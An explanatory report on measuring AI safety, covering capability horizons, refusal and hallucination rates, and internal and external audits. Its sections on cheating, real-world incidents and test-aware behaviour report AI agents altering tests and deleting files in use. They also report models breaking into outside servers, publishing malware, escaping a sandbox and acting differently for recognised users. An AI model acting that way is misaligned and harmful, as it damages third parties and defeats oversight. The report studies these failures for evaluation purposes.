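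Surveys of staff can reveal failures that no benchmark includes, because staff use the model every day. Suppose a developer asks 20 of its researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and none of them says yes. By the rule of three, up to 15% of all its researchers might still say yes. Ambiguity and conflicts of interest are probably bigger problems than sampling error. The researchers may have different ideas of what "replace" means, and they may own shares in the company, which would have to delay a release if they said yes. The answers would be more informative if the survey were anonymous and the developer defined its terms and set how many yeses would cross the threshold before anyone answered.

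### The time horizon

METR's time horizon is a way to express capability without a percentage score that runs out at 100. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks they pay skilled professionals to try them and average the times of the successful attempts. They then run the model six times on each task, check the runs for cheating, and fit a curve that relates success to human time. The curve has this form:

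chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the time horizon, and b determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a b of 1 would succeed at 80% of 3-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks that can differ widely. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real work.

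Time horizon estimates are very uncertain for strong models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the test has few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of those are guesses.

A simplified example shows how a shortage of long tasks produces such a range. Suppose a model succeeds at five of ten 16-hour tasks. Its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%, which corresponds to a horizon of about 4 to 70 hours if b is 1. Results on shorter tasks narrow the range, but only slightly once the model passes nearly all of them. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

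Other errors come from the measured times people take to complete tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR's trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, which makes horizons harder to use for risk thresholds, since a developer needs to know whether a particular model has crossed the threshold.

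Equal proportional increases in an AI system's time horizon may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

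### Harmful compliance and needless refusal

Like an attack success rate, a harmful compliance rate means little without a measure of needless refusal. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 harmful requests and 99,000 legitimate ones:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 1% | 3% |
| Needless refusal | 8% | 0.5% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 10 | 30 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 7,920 | 495 |

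Model A is the better choice if the harmful requests are about nerve agents, and Model B if they are about writing insults, so developers need a separate rate for each kind of harm.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, reports results for chemical and biological weapons separately. When Gray Swan used jailbreaks to ask for help with chemical weapons, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra complied in 1.4% of single attempts and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 5.7%. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. These attack success rates measure harmful compliance under pressure. The tracker's front page doesn't show how often the models refuse needlessly, so readers can't tell there whether the lower rates come with more refusals of legitimate requests.

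Deciding which refusals are needless can be hard. At launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would review and repair code but refused to write working demonstrations of attacks. Security staff use such demonstrations to confirm that a weakness is real, but criminals can use them to break in. OpenAI planned looser safeguards for defenders, in effect accepting that the same refusal could be right for one user and needless for another.

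### False answers

A language model that doesn't know a fact can admit it or guess. *AA-Omniscience*, a test from the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess wrong, using 6,000 factual questions in six subject areas. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong guesses as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those where it admitted not knowing. In November 2026, the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum reasoning effort.

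That does not mean that 59% of Astra's answers were wrong. If a model with this rate got 60 of 100 questions right, it would guess wrongly on 59% of the other 40, which is about 24, and decline to answer about 16. Two more invented models show how misleading the rate can be alone:

| | Right | False-answer rate | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with Astra's rate | 60 | 59% | 24 | 16 | 36 |
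| Knowledgeable model that always guesses | 79 | 100% | 21 | 0 | 58 |
| Ignorant model that rarely guesses | 10 | 8% | 7 | 83 | 3 |

The knowledgeable model has the worst possible false-answer rate but gives fewer wrong answers than the model with Astra's rate. The ignorant model gives the fewest wrong answers but is nearly useless. These cases are realistic. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2 answered the highest share of questions correctly (79%), while LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the three lowest false-answer rates (8%).

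The firm therefore also publishes a net score, which adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives none for declining. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests without such a penalty encourage developers to build models that attempt every question. But under the net score, a right answer cancels out a wrong one, which is far too lenient for a system that advises on drug doses.

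Developers' own rates can look very different. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and found that the stated hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% on the same day. The figure for the previous model also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. The 2% and the 59% come from different tests and different versions of Astra, so they don't contradict each other, but a buyer who saw only the words "hallucination rate" could easily treat them as comparable.

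### Cheating

Developers call it reward hacking when a model satisfies the checks on a task while violating its purpose, for example by altering the tests that its code is supposed to pass. Gray Swan's cheating rate is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one of them, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes. These are some of the results for the 20 models tested:

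| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for that. As with attacks, failures can be concentrated in a few scenarios without the average showing it. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and a customer could avoid the problem by not using the model for that kind of job.

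Cheating rates from different testers are rarely comparable. AISI counts attempts, meaning any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the permitted scope. NIST reported successful cheating that human reviewers had confirmed. If a model tried to cheat in 12 of 100 runs and reviewers confirmed that it succeeded in three, its rate would be 12% by AISI's method and 3% by NIST's.

Both teams also warn that their tools for reading the records of runs may miss cases, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by planting loopholes in the tasks, so that software can detect when a model uses one. Results from planted loopholes are weak evidence of how often a model will find one that nobody planted.

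A cheating rate measured on one agent at a time may be much too low for agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt, 34% of agents cheated. A company that plans to run agents in teams should therefore test them in teams.

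The severity of cheating matters as well as its frequency. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. A weak model might edit a test file, while a stronger one might break into another company's server.

### Incidents in real use

Incidents are the most direct evidence of harm, but nobody has a complete count. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users whose AI agents misbehaved. A language model rated 3.4% of them as severe, 17.1% as significant, and nearly 80% as involving minor harm or none. The site does not present the reports as verified events. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a small annoyance, and the collection, like other public incident counts, lacks the total number of agent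 uses needed to calculate an incident rate.

A developer that searches its own records for incidents can still miss some. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but left out some others in which the model also had internet access. In September, Anthropic reported that the omitted transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The increase from three incidents to four came from a better search rather than a change in the models.

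### Models that treat tests differently

A test result is useful only if the model behaves similarly outside the test. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual. Anthropic's incidents raise the opposite possibility, that a model does harm because it treats the real world as a test.

All four incidents happened in cybersecurity exercises in which the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

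Mythos 5 had written repeatedly in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted this explanation. Anthropic withdrew that judgment in September, after researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed what the model did, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever let it continue the task.

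Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the company was part of the exercise. In another case, an internal research model at first concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped the attack when it realized its mistake, but usually continued when researchers reran the episode.

Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehavior this severe in its pre-release tests. It has since built a simulation of the Mythos 5 case. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The improvement is large, but the 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. They might also mistake the real internet for a simulation and do harm there, or they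 might notice the difference and stop.

Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to establish whether its actions were real or whether it knew they were. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. After an incident in AISI's own tests, its researchers were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

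Models can also behave differently depending on who is asking. In a study published with the research group Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities through email addresses, folder names and memory files. The identities comprised 70 well-known AI figures, 70 invented people at the same organizations, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 members of the general public. The models then predicted their own behavior in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chance of solving hard problems, graded answers and responded to borderline requests. All four tasks were unrelated to the user.

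| Outcome | Well-known AI figures, compared with the public | Amanda Askell, compared with the public |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence that the model would act as it said | −1.4 points | −5.0 points |
| Responses that showed suspicion of a borderline request | Varied by person | −7.3 points |
| Responses that gave substantive help with a borderline request | Varied by person | +8.1 points |

The average effects were too small to change most safety scores, and outright refusals were about equally common for well-known AI figures and the public. Effects were larger for particular people, especially safety researchers, who took eight of the top ten places. Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Stated confidence was lower for Askell in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically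 significant in 16. When they repeated the full experiment on a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, safety researchers again took eight of the top ten places, but Askell ranked 45th.

In the main experiment, a grader found that the models mentioned a possible test in only 1.5% of trials and a recognizable user in only 0.84%. Explicit mentions have become rarer in most newer models, but the changes in behavior remain.

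Many safety tests use invented names and companies, so they would miss behavior that depends on a real person's identity. Invented employees of AI organizations also produced similar but weaker effects, so an evaluator who logs in with a work email address may measure behavior that customers never see. Testers can reduce both problems by repeating a sample of their tests under different identities and comparing the results with records of real use.

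### Outside scorecards

Several organizations combine safety indicators into public scorecards, which measure different things. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores disclosure. It awards points for publishing specific information on topics such as training data and risk testing, so a company can earn a point by publishing a bad result. The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, tries to score conduct. A panel of experts grades companies in areas such as risk assessment and governance, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Gray Swan's tracker measures how models behave in Gray Swan's own tests.

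A developer that runs a single poor test and publishes every detail would do better on the transparency index than one that tests its models thoroughly and publishes almost nothing. It might also do better on the AI Safety Index, since a panel can't give much credit for work it has not seen. Gray Swan's results don't depend on what developers publish, but Gray Swan tests released models, so a model used only internally, like the research model in Anthropic's incidents, would not get a score.

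## What can internal assurance establish?

Unlike outside scorecard makers, a company's own staff can examine everything it builds, including models that only employees use. How much to trust their findings depends partly on who does the examining and whom they answer to.

### Who measures, who checks and who can stop a release

Many companies divide this work among three groups, which auditors call the three lines. The first line builds and runs the system. The second, usually a risk or compliance team, sets rules for the builders and challenges their work. The third is internal audit, which examines how well the other two do their jobs and reports to the board of directors. At the bank from the lending example, the three lines might divide the work like this:

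| Line | Work on the impact ratio | Power over the release of a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Lending model team | Calculates the ratio and explains any change | Proposes the release |
| Risk team | Sets the target, checks the calculation and questions the explanation | Can block the release or refer it to a senior executive |
| Internal audit | Rebuilds the ratio from original records from time to time, and checks whether the risk team's objections changed anything | Usually none, but can take a problem to the board |

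Internal auditors usually don't approve releases, because they would later have to judge their own decisions. They can still affect a release, since the board can tell the chief executive to wait.

The division works only if the lines are separate in practice. If the head of lending also supervises the risk team, one person controls the calculation, the target and the release. The same problem arises if an executive can overrule the risk team without telling anyone. The bank can require written reasons for each override and report the number of overrides to the board as a governance indicator.

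### An audit during development

An early design for internal AI audits came from a group who mostly worked at Google. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed that a dedicated team of employees audit a product while their colleagues are still developing it. Outside audits tended to come after release, when a system had already affected people. The internal audit compares the product with the company's own declared principles, in five stages known as SMACTR. One of the paper's two invented cases is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles:

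| Stage | What the auditors do | In the photo booth case |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the product's purpose and whom it could harm | The stakes look low, since the worst result seems to be an unhappy customer |
| Mapping | Interview staff, record who is responsible for what, and start a list of possible failures | The booth may exclude autistic people and people from cultures where smiling is less usual |
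| Artifact collection | Gather the documents that describe the data and the model | About 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, then rank each risk by likelihood and severity | The detector works less well for some underrepresented groups |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs | The company retrains the model on more varied faces and leaves the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on |

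The list of possible failures comes from "failure modes and effects analysis", a method from safety engineering. The auditors use the list to decide what to test, so they spend most of their effort on the most likely and most harmful failures. Each stage also produces documents. The product team supplies the requirements and descriptions of its data and models, the auditors write the impact assessment and risk ranking, and the two groups write the repair plan together. The final report draws on all of these, so a later reader can reconstruct how the company made its decisions.

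The other invented client wants a tool to screen for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family that might have recovered, and a missed case could lead to a child's death. The same five stages might lead the developer to delay or cancel this project.

Raji and colleagues warn auditors against treating metrics as ends in themselves, since which errors to reduce depends on the organization's values. They also ask how close to equal a model's performance across groups must be to be acceptable, but do not answer the question.

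The paper explains how to run such an audit, but both of its cases are invented, so it doesn't show that an audit catches problems a normal review would miss. Its auditors are also less independent than third-line internal auditors, because they may write missing documents themselves and they help plan the repairs. Somebody else should therefore check later whether the repairs worked.

### Internal audit at frontier developers

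*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies the older corporate model of internal audit to frontier developers. A chief audit executive ranks the company's risks and draws up a plan, usually for the next 12 months, and the board approves it. In the paper's sample plan, auditors spend 100 days on tests of a model's hacking ability, 100 on the filters that block harmful output, and 80 on incident response.

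The proposal responds partly to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign the code must make someone responsible for assessing whether they manage the most serious risks adequately, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. Developers can choose who does the assessment. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at these companies extended beyond particular models and security certificates to the organization as a whole.

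They divide the risks into three levels:

| Level | What auditors check | How quickly findings go out of date | What this level misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether capability tests are accurate and safeguards block harmful output | Quickly, because attackers find new methods | Theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work |
| System | Whether access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response work in daily use | More slowly | How often attacks on the model succeed |
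| Governance | Whether the right people decide on releases, with the right information | Slowest | Whether the technical controls work |

Governance audits are the cheapest kind and disrupt engineers least, but on their own they can be badly misleading. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had a risk register and written incident-handling procedures, but it had left known software weaknesses unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

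A company can staff internal audit with its own employees, hire an outside firm to do everything, or combine the two. Employees know the systems and can work inside the company's security perimeter, but few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Those who do often come from the safety team, and they would need a waiting period before auditing controls they had helped design. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but the company would have to share its most sensitive information with outsiders. Gomez and colleagues find a mixed arrangement the most flexible, with an internal chief audit executive who brings in specialists. Companies can change the arrangement as they grow. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 but did most of it in-house by 2024.

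Timing is a harder problem because companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, while frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days. About three new models could therefore appear between audits. An urgent review takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. Software could check some controls continuously, but someone would then have to audit that software.

The proposal also raises problems of access and workload. Internal auditors normally expect to see whatever they need, but giving more people access to a dangerous model's weights makes the weights easier to steal. Auditors could examine such material in a "clean room", where they can't copy anything or connect to outside networks. If the company still withholds technical evidence, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain why. Frequent audits also take time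 from the safety staff whose work they are supposed to strengthen. The proposal is based on practice in other industries, so it is not yet clear how well it would work at a frontier developer.

### What insiders can do

Access is the main advantage of internal assurance. Raji and colleagues point out that outside auditors often see only a model's outputs, while employees can examine training data, earlier versions and the decisions behind them. Employees can also start assessing a system before release, when changing the design is easier and nobody has been harmed. They can follow a metric every day, and they work with the people who can fix the problems they find.

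Internal records also let a company test a fix against a real failure. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, OpenAI later ran new monitoring software on records of the episode, and the software flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Few outsiders could have run that test. It is weaker evidence of how the software would perform in the next incident, because people who build monitors after a break-in know what to look for.

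### Testing a reported figure

Suppose an internal auditor with full access checks the bank's reported impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the target of 0.85.

The auditor first asks for the database query that produced the figure and compares its total with the log of incoming applications. The log has 10,600 applications and the query counted 10,000. The query had dropped everyone who left the "employer" box empty, and the model had refused all 600 of them, 500 women and 100 men. Putting them back lowers the ratio to 0.81, which misses the target.

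Next she reruns a sample. After confirming that she has the version of the model that made the decisions, she gives it 200 randomly chosen applications, and every answer matches the record. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of the records could still be wrong, or about 159 decisions. If all of those were women whom the model had refused but the records listed as approved, the true ratio would be about 0.74. She therefore checks 300 of the women's approvals as well. If they all match, there are probably no more than about 18 such errors, too few to change the ratio much. (A language model may answer differently each time, so there she would compare approval rates over repeated runs.)

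Finally, she looks for systems that the figure leaves out. By checking payments to suppliers, she finds a second model, which decides on small loans in the bank's phone app. It approved 300 of 1,000 women and 450 of 1,000 men, a ratio of 0.67.

| Stage of the check | Women approved | Men approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure the team reported | 1,800 of 4,000 | 3,000 of 6,000 | 0.90 |
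| With the missing refusals | 1,800 of 4,500 | 3,000 of 6,100 | 0.81 |
| With the phone app's model | 2,100 of 5,500 | 3,450 of 7,100 | 0.79 |

The team's arithmetic was correct, and the errors came from what it counted. The auditor would report the app's ratio separately, because the combined figure hides how poor it is. She would also find out when the team wrote the query. A filter that has been there for years is probably an oversight, while one that appeared after a bad quarter needs an explanation. Her report would then name a person responsible for the repair and set a deadline.

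The same approach works at a frontier developer. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing digital fingerprints of the tested and released models to confirm they are identical. Auditors can also compare past releases with the company's risk thresholds and look for cases where its safety policy stopped or changed a release. If they find none, the policy may be ineffective, or the company may never have built a model that exceeded its thresholds.

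### Pressure and shared assumptions

An employee who finds a serious problem may delay a product that her colleagues' bonuses depend on. A board can protect its chief auditor by deciding the auditor's pay and dismissal itself, but this does little to protect the engineer who has to report the problem to the auditor. The board also has an interest in the company's success. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organization they examine, and that an audit can become a way to manage the organization's reputation.

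Honest auditors can also miss a problem because they think like the people they audit. If everyone at the bank takes "applicant" to mean someone who completed the form, nobody will look for the people who left a box empty. Raji and colleagues recommend including independent experts and members of marginalized groups in the ethical review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

Even an excellent internal audit may not convince outsiders. They usually can't see the report, so they can't easily tell a company with clean audits from one that doesn't disclose bad results. Gomez and colleagues note that people may see internal auditors as "marking one's own homework".

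The campaign groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC go further, arguing that regulation built mainly on audits, especially audits by companies themselves or their contractors, tends to strengthen the largest firms and weaken enforcement. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), by NTIA, the US government's adviser on telecommunications and information policy, quotes this objection but recommends a mix of internal and independent evaluation. In NTIA's view, outside evaluators could check internal assessments if companies let them see the results. That seems the better answer, because an outsider starting from nothing would probably never have found the bank's missing applications.

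### Can staff report bad results?

Internal assurance depends on employees being able to report bad news. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about whether they can, especially when an outsider is asking. The company dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

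OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers over confidentiality. A spokesperson told CBS News that the company's investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On October 9, OpenAI called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not publish the details. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

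The researchers gave their account on social media and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each described a different situation:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.
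- Wang said that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. The letter adds that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The three also denied leaking information about harder-to-monitor model designs to the press. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the METR investigation while it was under way, and that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They feared that the company would use the case to limit outside auditors' access.

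More details emerged later in October. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety research group Redwood Research. The company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

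The public evidence does not settle who is right. Disappearing messages could have hidden a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. The two sides disagree most about the rules, which OpenAI called "clear" and the researchers described as unfinished. The written policies in force at the time and a record of what each person shared would resolve much of this. A single motive may not explain all three cases, since the reason Wang was given had nothing to do with METR.

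The dispute matters for assurance even if OpenAI was justified. Employees who don't know what they may tell an outside examiner will probably say less, and the examiner may not realize what is missing. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with external safety organizations. Such rules would also make real breaches of confidentiality easier to identify.

Reporting a problem also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals on October 29. Citing The New York Times, they said that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time.

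An internal auditor can examine such cases much as she would a reported figure. She can trace each concern that staff raised over the past year to a person with the power to act, then record what that person decided and what later happened to the employee who spoke up. She would also need confidential interviews, because people who are afraid to raise a concern leave no record of it.

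## What can external auditors establish, and what access do they need?

External auditors have less reason than employees to fear giving a company bad news, but they usually see much less of its work. What they can conclude depends on the kind of audit and on what the company lets them examine.

### Kinds of outside work

Suppose the bank from the lending example wants to buy an AI assistant from a frontier developer. The developer could offer evidence from several kinds of outside work:

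| Kind of work | What the outsiders do | Conclusion it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Model test | Try attacks or tasks on the model | "Our attacks succeeded in 12% of attempts on this version" |
| Criterion audit | Compare evidence with fixed, published conditions | "The system meets the requirements of this law" |
| Review of a risk report | Check the company's own argument and evidence for gaps | "The evidence supports the company's conclusion, with two exceptions" |
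| Certification of a management system | Compare policies, roles and records with ISO/IEC 42001 | "The company has a system for managing AI risks" |
| Combined scheme | Examine the company's controls and test its product | "The controls meet the criteria, and the agent passed the tests" |

A model test gives the most concrete result, but it covers only one version of the product and the attacks or tasks the testers tried.

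Lam and colleagues set four conditions for a criterion audit. The criteria must be public, so that readers know what the auditor looked for, and the audit must measure compliance with a particular law or other set of requirements. Auditors must have standardized training and accreditation, and at least some results must be public. They apply this design to New York City's bias audit law, which covers automated tools used in hiring and promotion. Lam and colleagues also require formal access to the system, so ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS would not qualify, although it shows how much outsiders can find without it.

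A review of a risk report starts from the company's own account of its risks, which saves time and lets the reviewers concentrate on the weakest evidence. But they may overlook a risk the company never considered. An early example of this kind of review is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work.

According to ERM CVS's *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System*, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate provides assurance that a suitable management system is in place at the time of the audit, but does not guarantee "specific AI performance outcomes". ERM CVS sells these certificates, so it has no reason to understate what they prove. A bank could hold one while its lending model had an impact ratio of 0.70, as long as the bank tracked the ratio and had a process for responding.

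The certificate may also cover less than a buyer expects. The certified "organization" can be a single department, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, so a bank could certify its fraud team and leave out lending. The separate standard for certifiers covers how long audits should take, follow-up audits, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*.

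### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

In October 2026, the AICPA, which represents American certified public accountants, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a combined scheme. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

The scheme combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Under SOC 2, independent accountants assess an organization's controls over its information systems (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). AIUC-1 covers data protection, operational boundaries, resistance to attack and error prevention (CPA Practice Advisor, *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026). Sensiba, a firm provisionally accredited to audit against AIUC-1, contrasts ISO 42001's high-level governance with AIUC-1's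 focus on the security of the agents themselves.

The combination comes closer to measuring outcomes than a management certificate does, because it includes technical tests. KPMG, for example, had its own agent undergo independent adversarial testing to earn the AIUC-1 certificate. Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that AIUC-1 also includes retesting every quarter. Desai runs Schellman, which provides AI assurance services and certified the AI agents of Fieldguide, a software company.

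A pass still has the limits of any robustness test, so the bank should ask which attacks the testers tried and how often they succeeded. It should also check which edition of the SOC 2 criteria the accountants used, because the AICPA is revising them and accepting comments until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

### Black-box, gray-box and white-box access

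Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds of access in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for external audits of frontier developers. Gray-box access includes everything in black-box access, and white-box access includes everything in gray-box access. "Outside-the-box" access is separate and can accompany any of the other three.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What it helps to rule out |
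|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Failures that the auditor's own prompts would readily produce |
| Gray-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities of possible outputs | Failures too rare to appear in a sample of outputs |
| White-box | The model's weights, design and all its internal activity | Hidden behavior that ordinary prompts do not trigger, as far as current methods can find it |
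| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, documents and special versions of the model | Harmless results that come only from a safety filter, or gaps between the company's report and its records |

Access to output probabilities can save a lot of testing. Suppose the bank's assistant reads a suspicious email and must answer "pay" or "refuse". If an auditor runs the case 300 times and the assistant always refuses, then by the rule of three, the chance of "pay" could still be as high as 1%. With gray-box access, she might read directly that the chance is 0.02%. This works best for short answers, because a harmful essay can take countless forms and a model that reasons first can reach its answer by many routes.

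Access to a version of the model without safety training helps an auditor tell whether the model is unable to answer a question or is refusing to. If the public model gives useful answers to 5% of questions about weapons and the version without safety training gives them to 60%, the public model's low rate depends on safeguards that an attacker might remove. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on her own examples, to see whether it has abilities that prompting did not reveal.

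Auditors should list exactly what access they received, because the labels for access levels vary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes seeing a model's written reasoning as black-box access and fine-tuning on custom data as gray-box access. Brundage and colleagues class seeing the reasoning as gray-box access and fine-tuning as outside-the-box access.

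Auditors also need background information and time. If a company shares the assistant's system prompt (its standing instructions), the auditor can tell whether those instructions caused a refusal. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer evaluation carries the risk that the developer may change the model before release.

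Deeper access creates security risks. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and details of its filters could help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks. For example, an auditor can study a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets each side keep its material private, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

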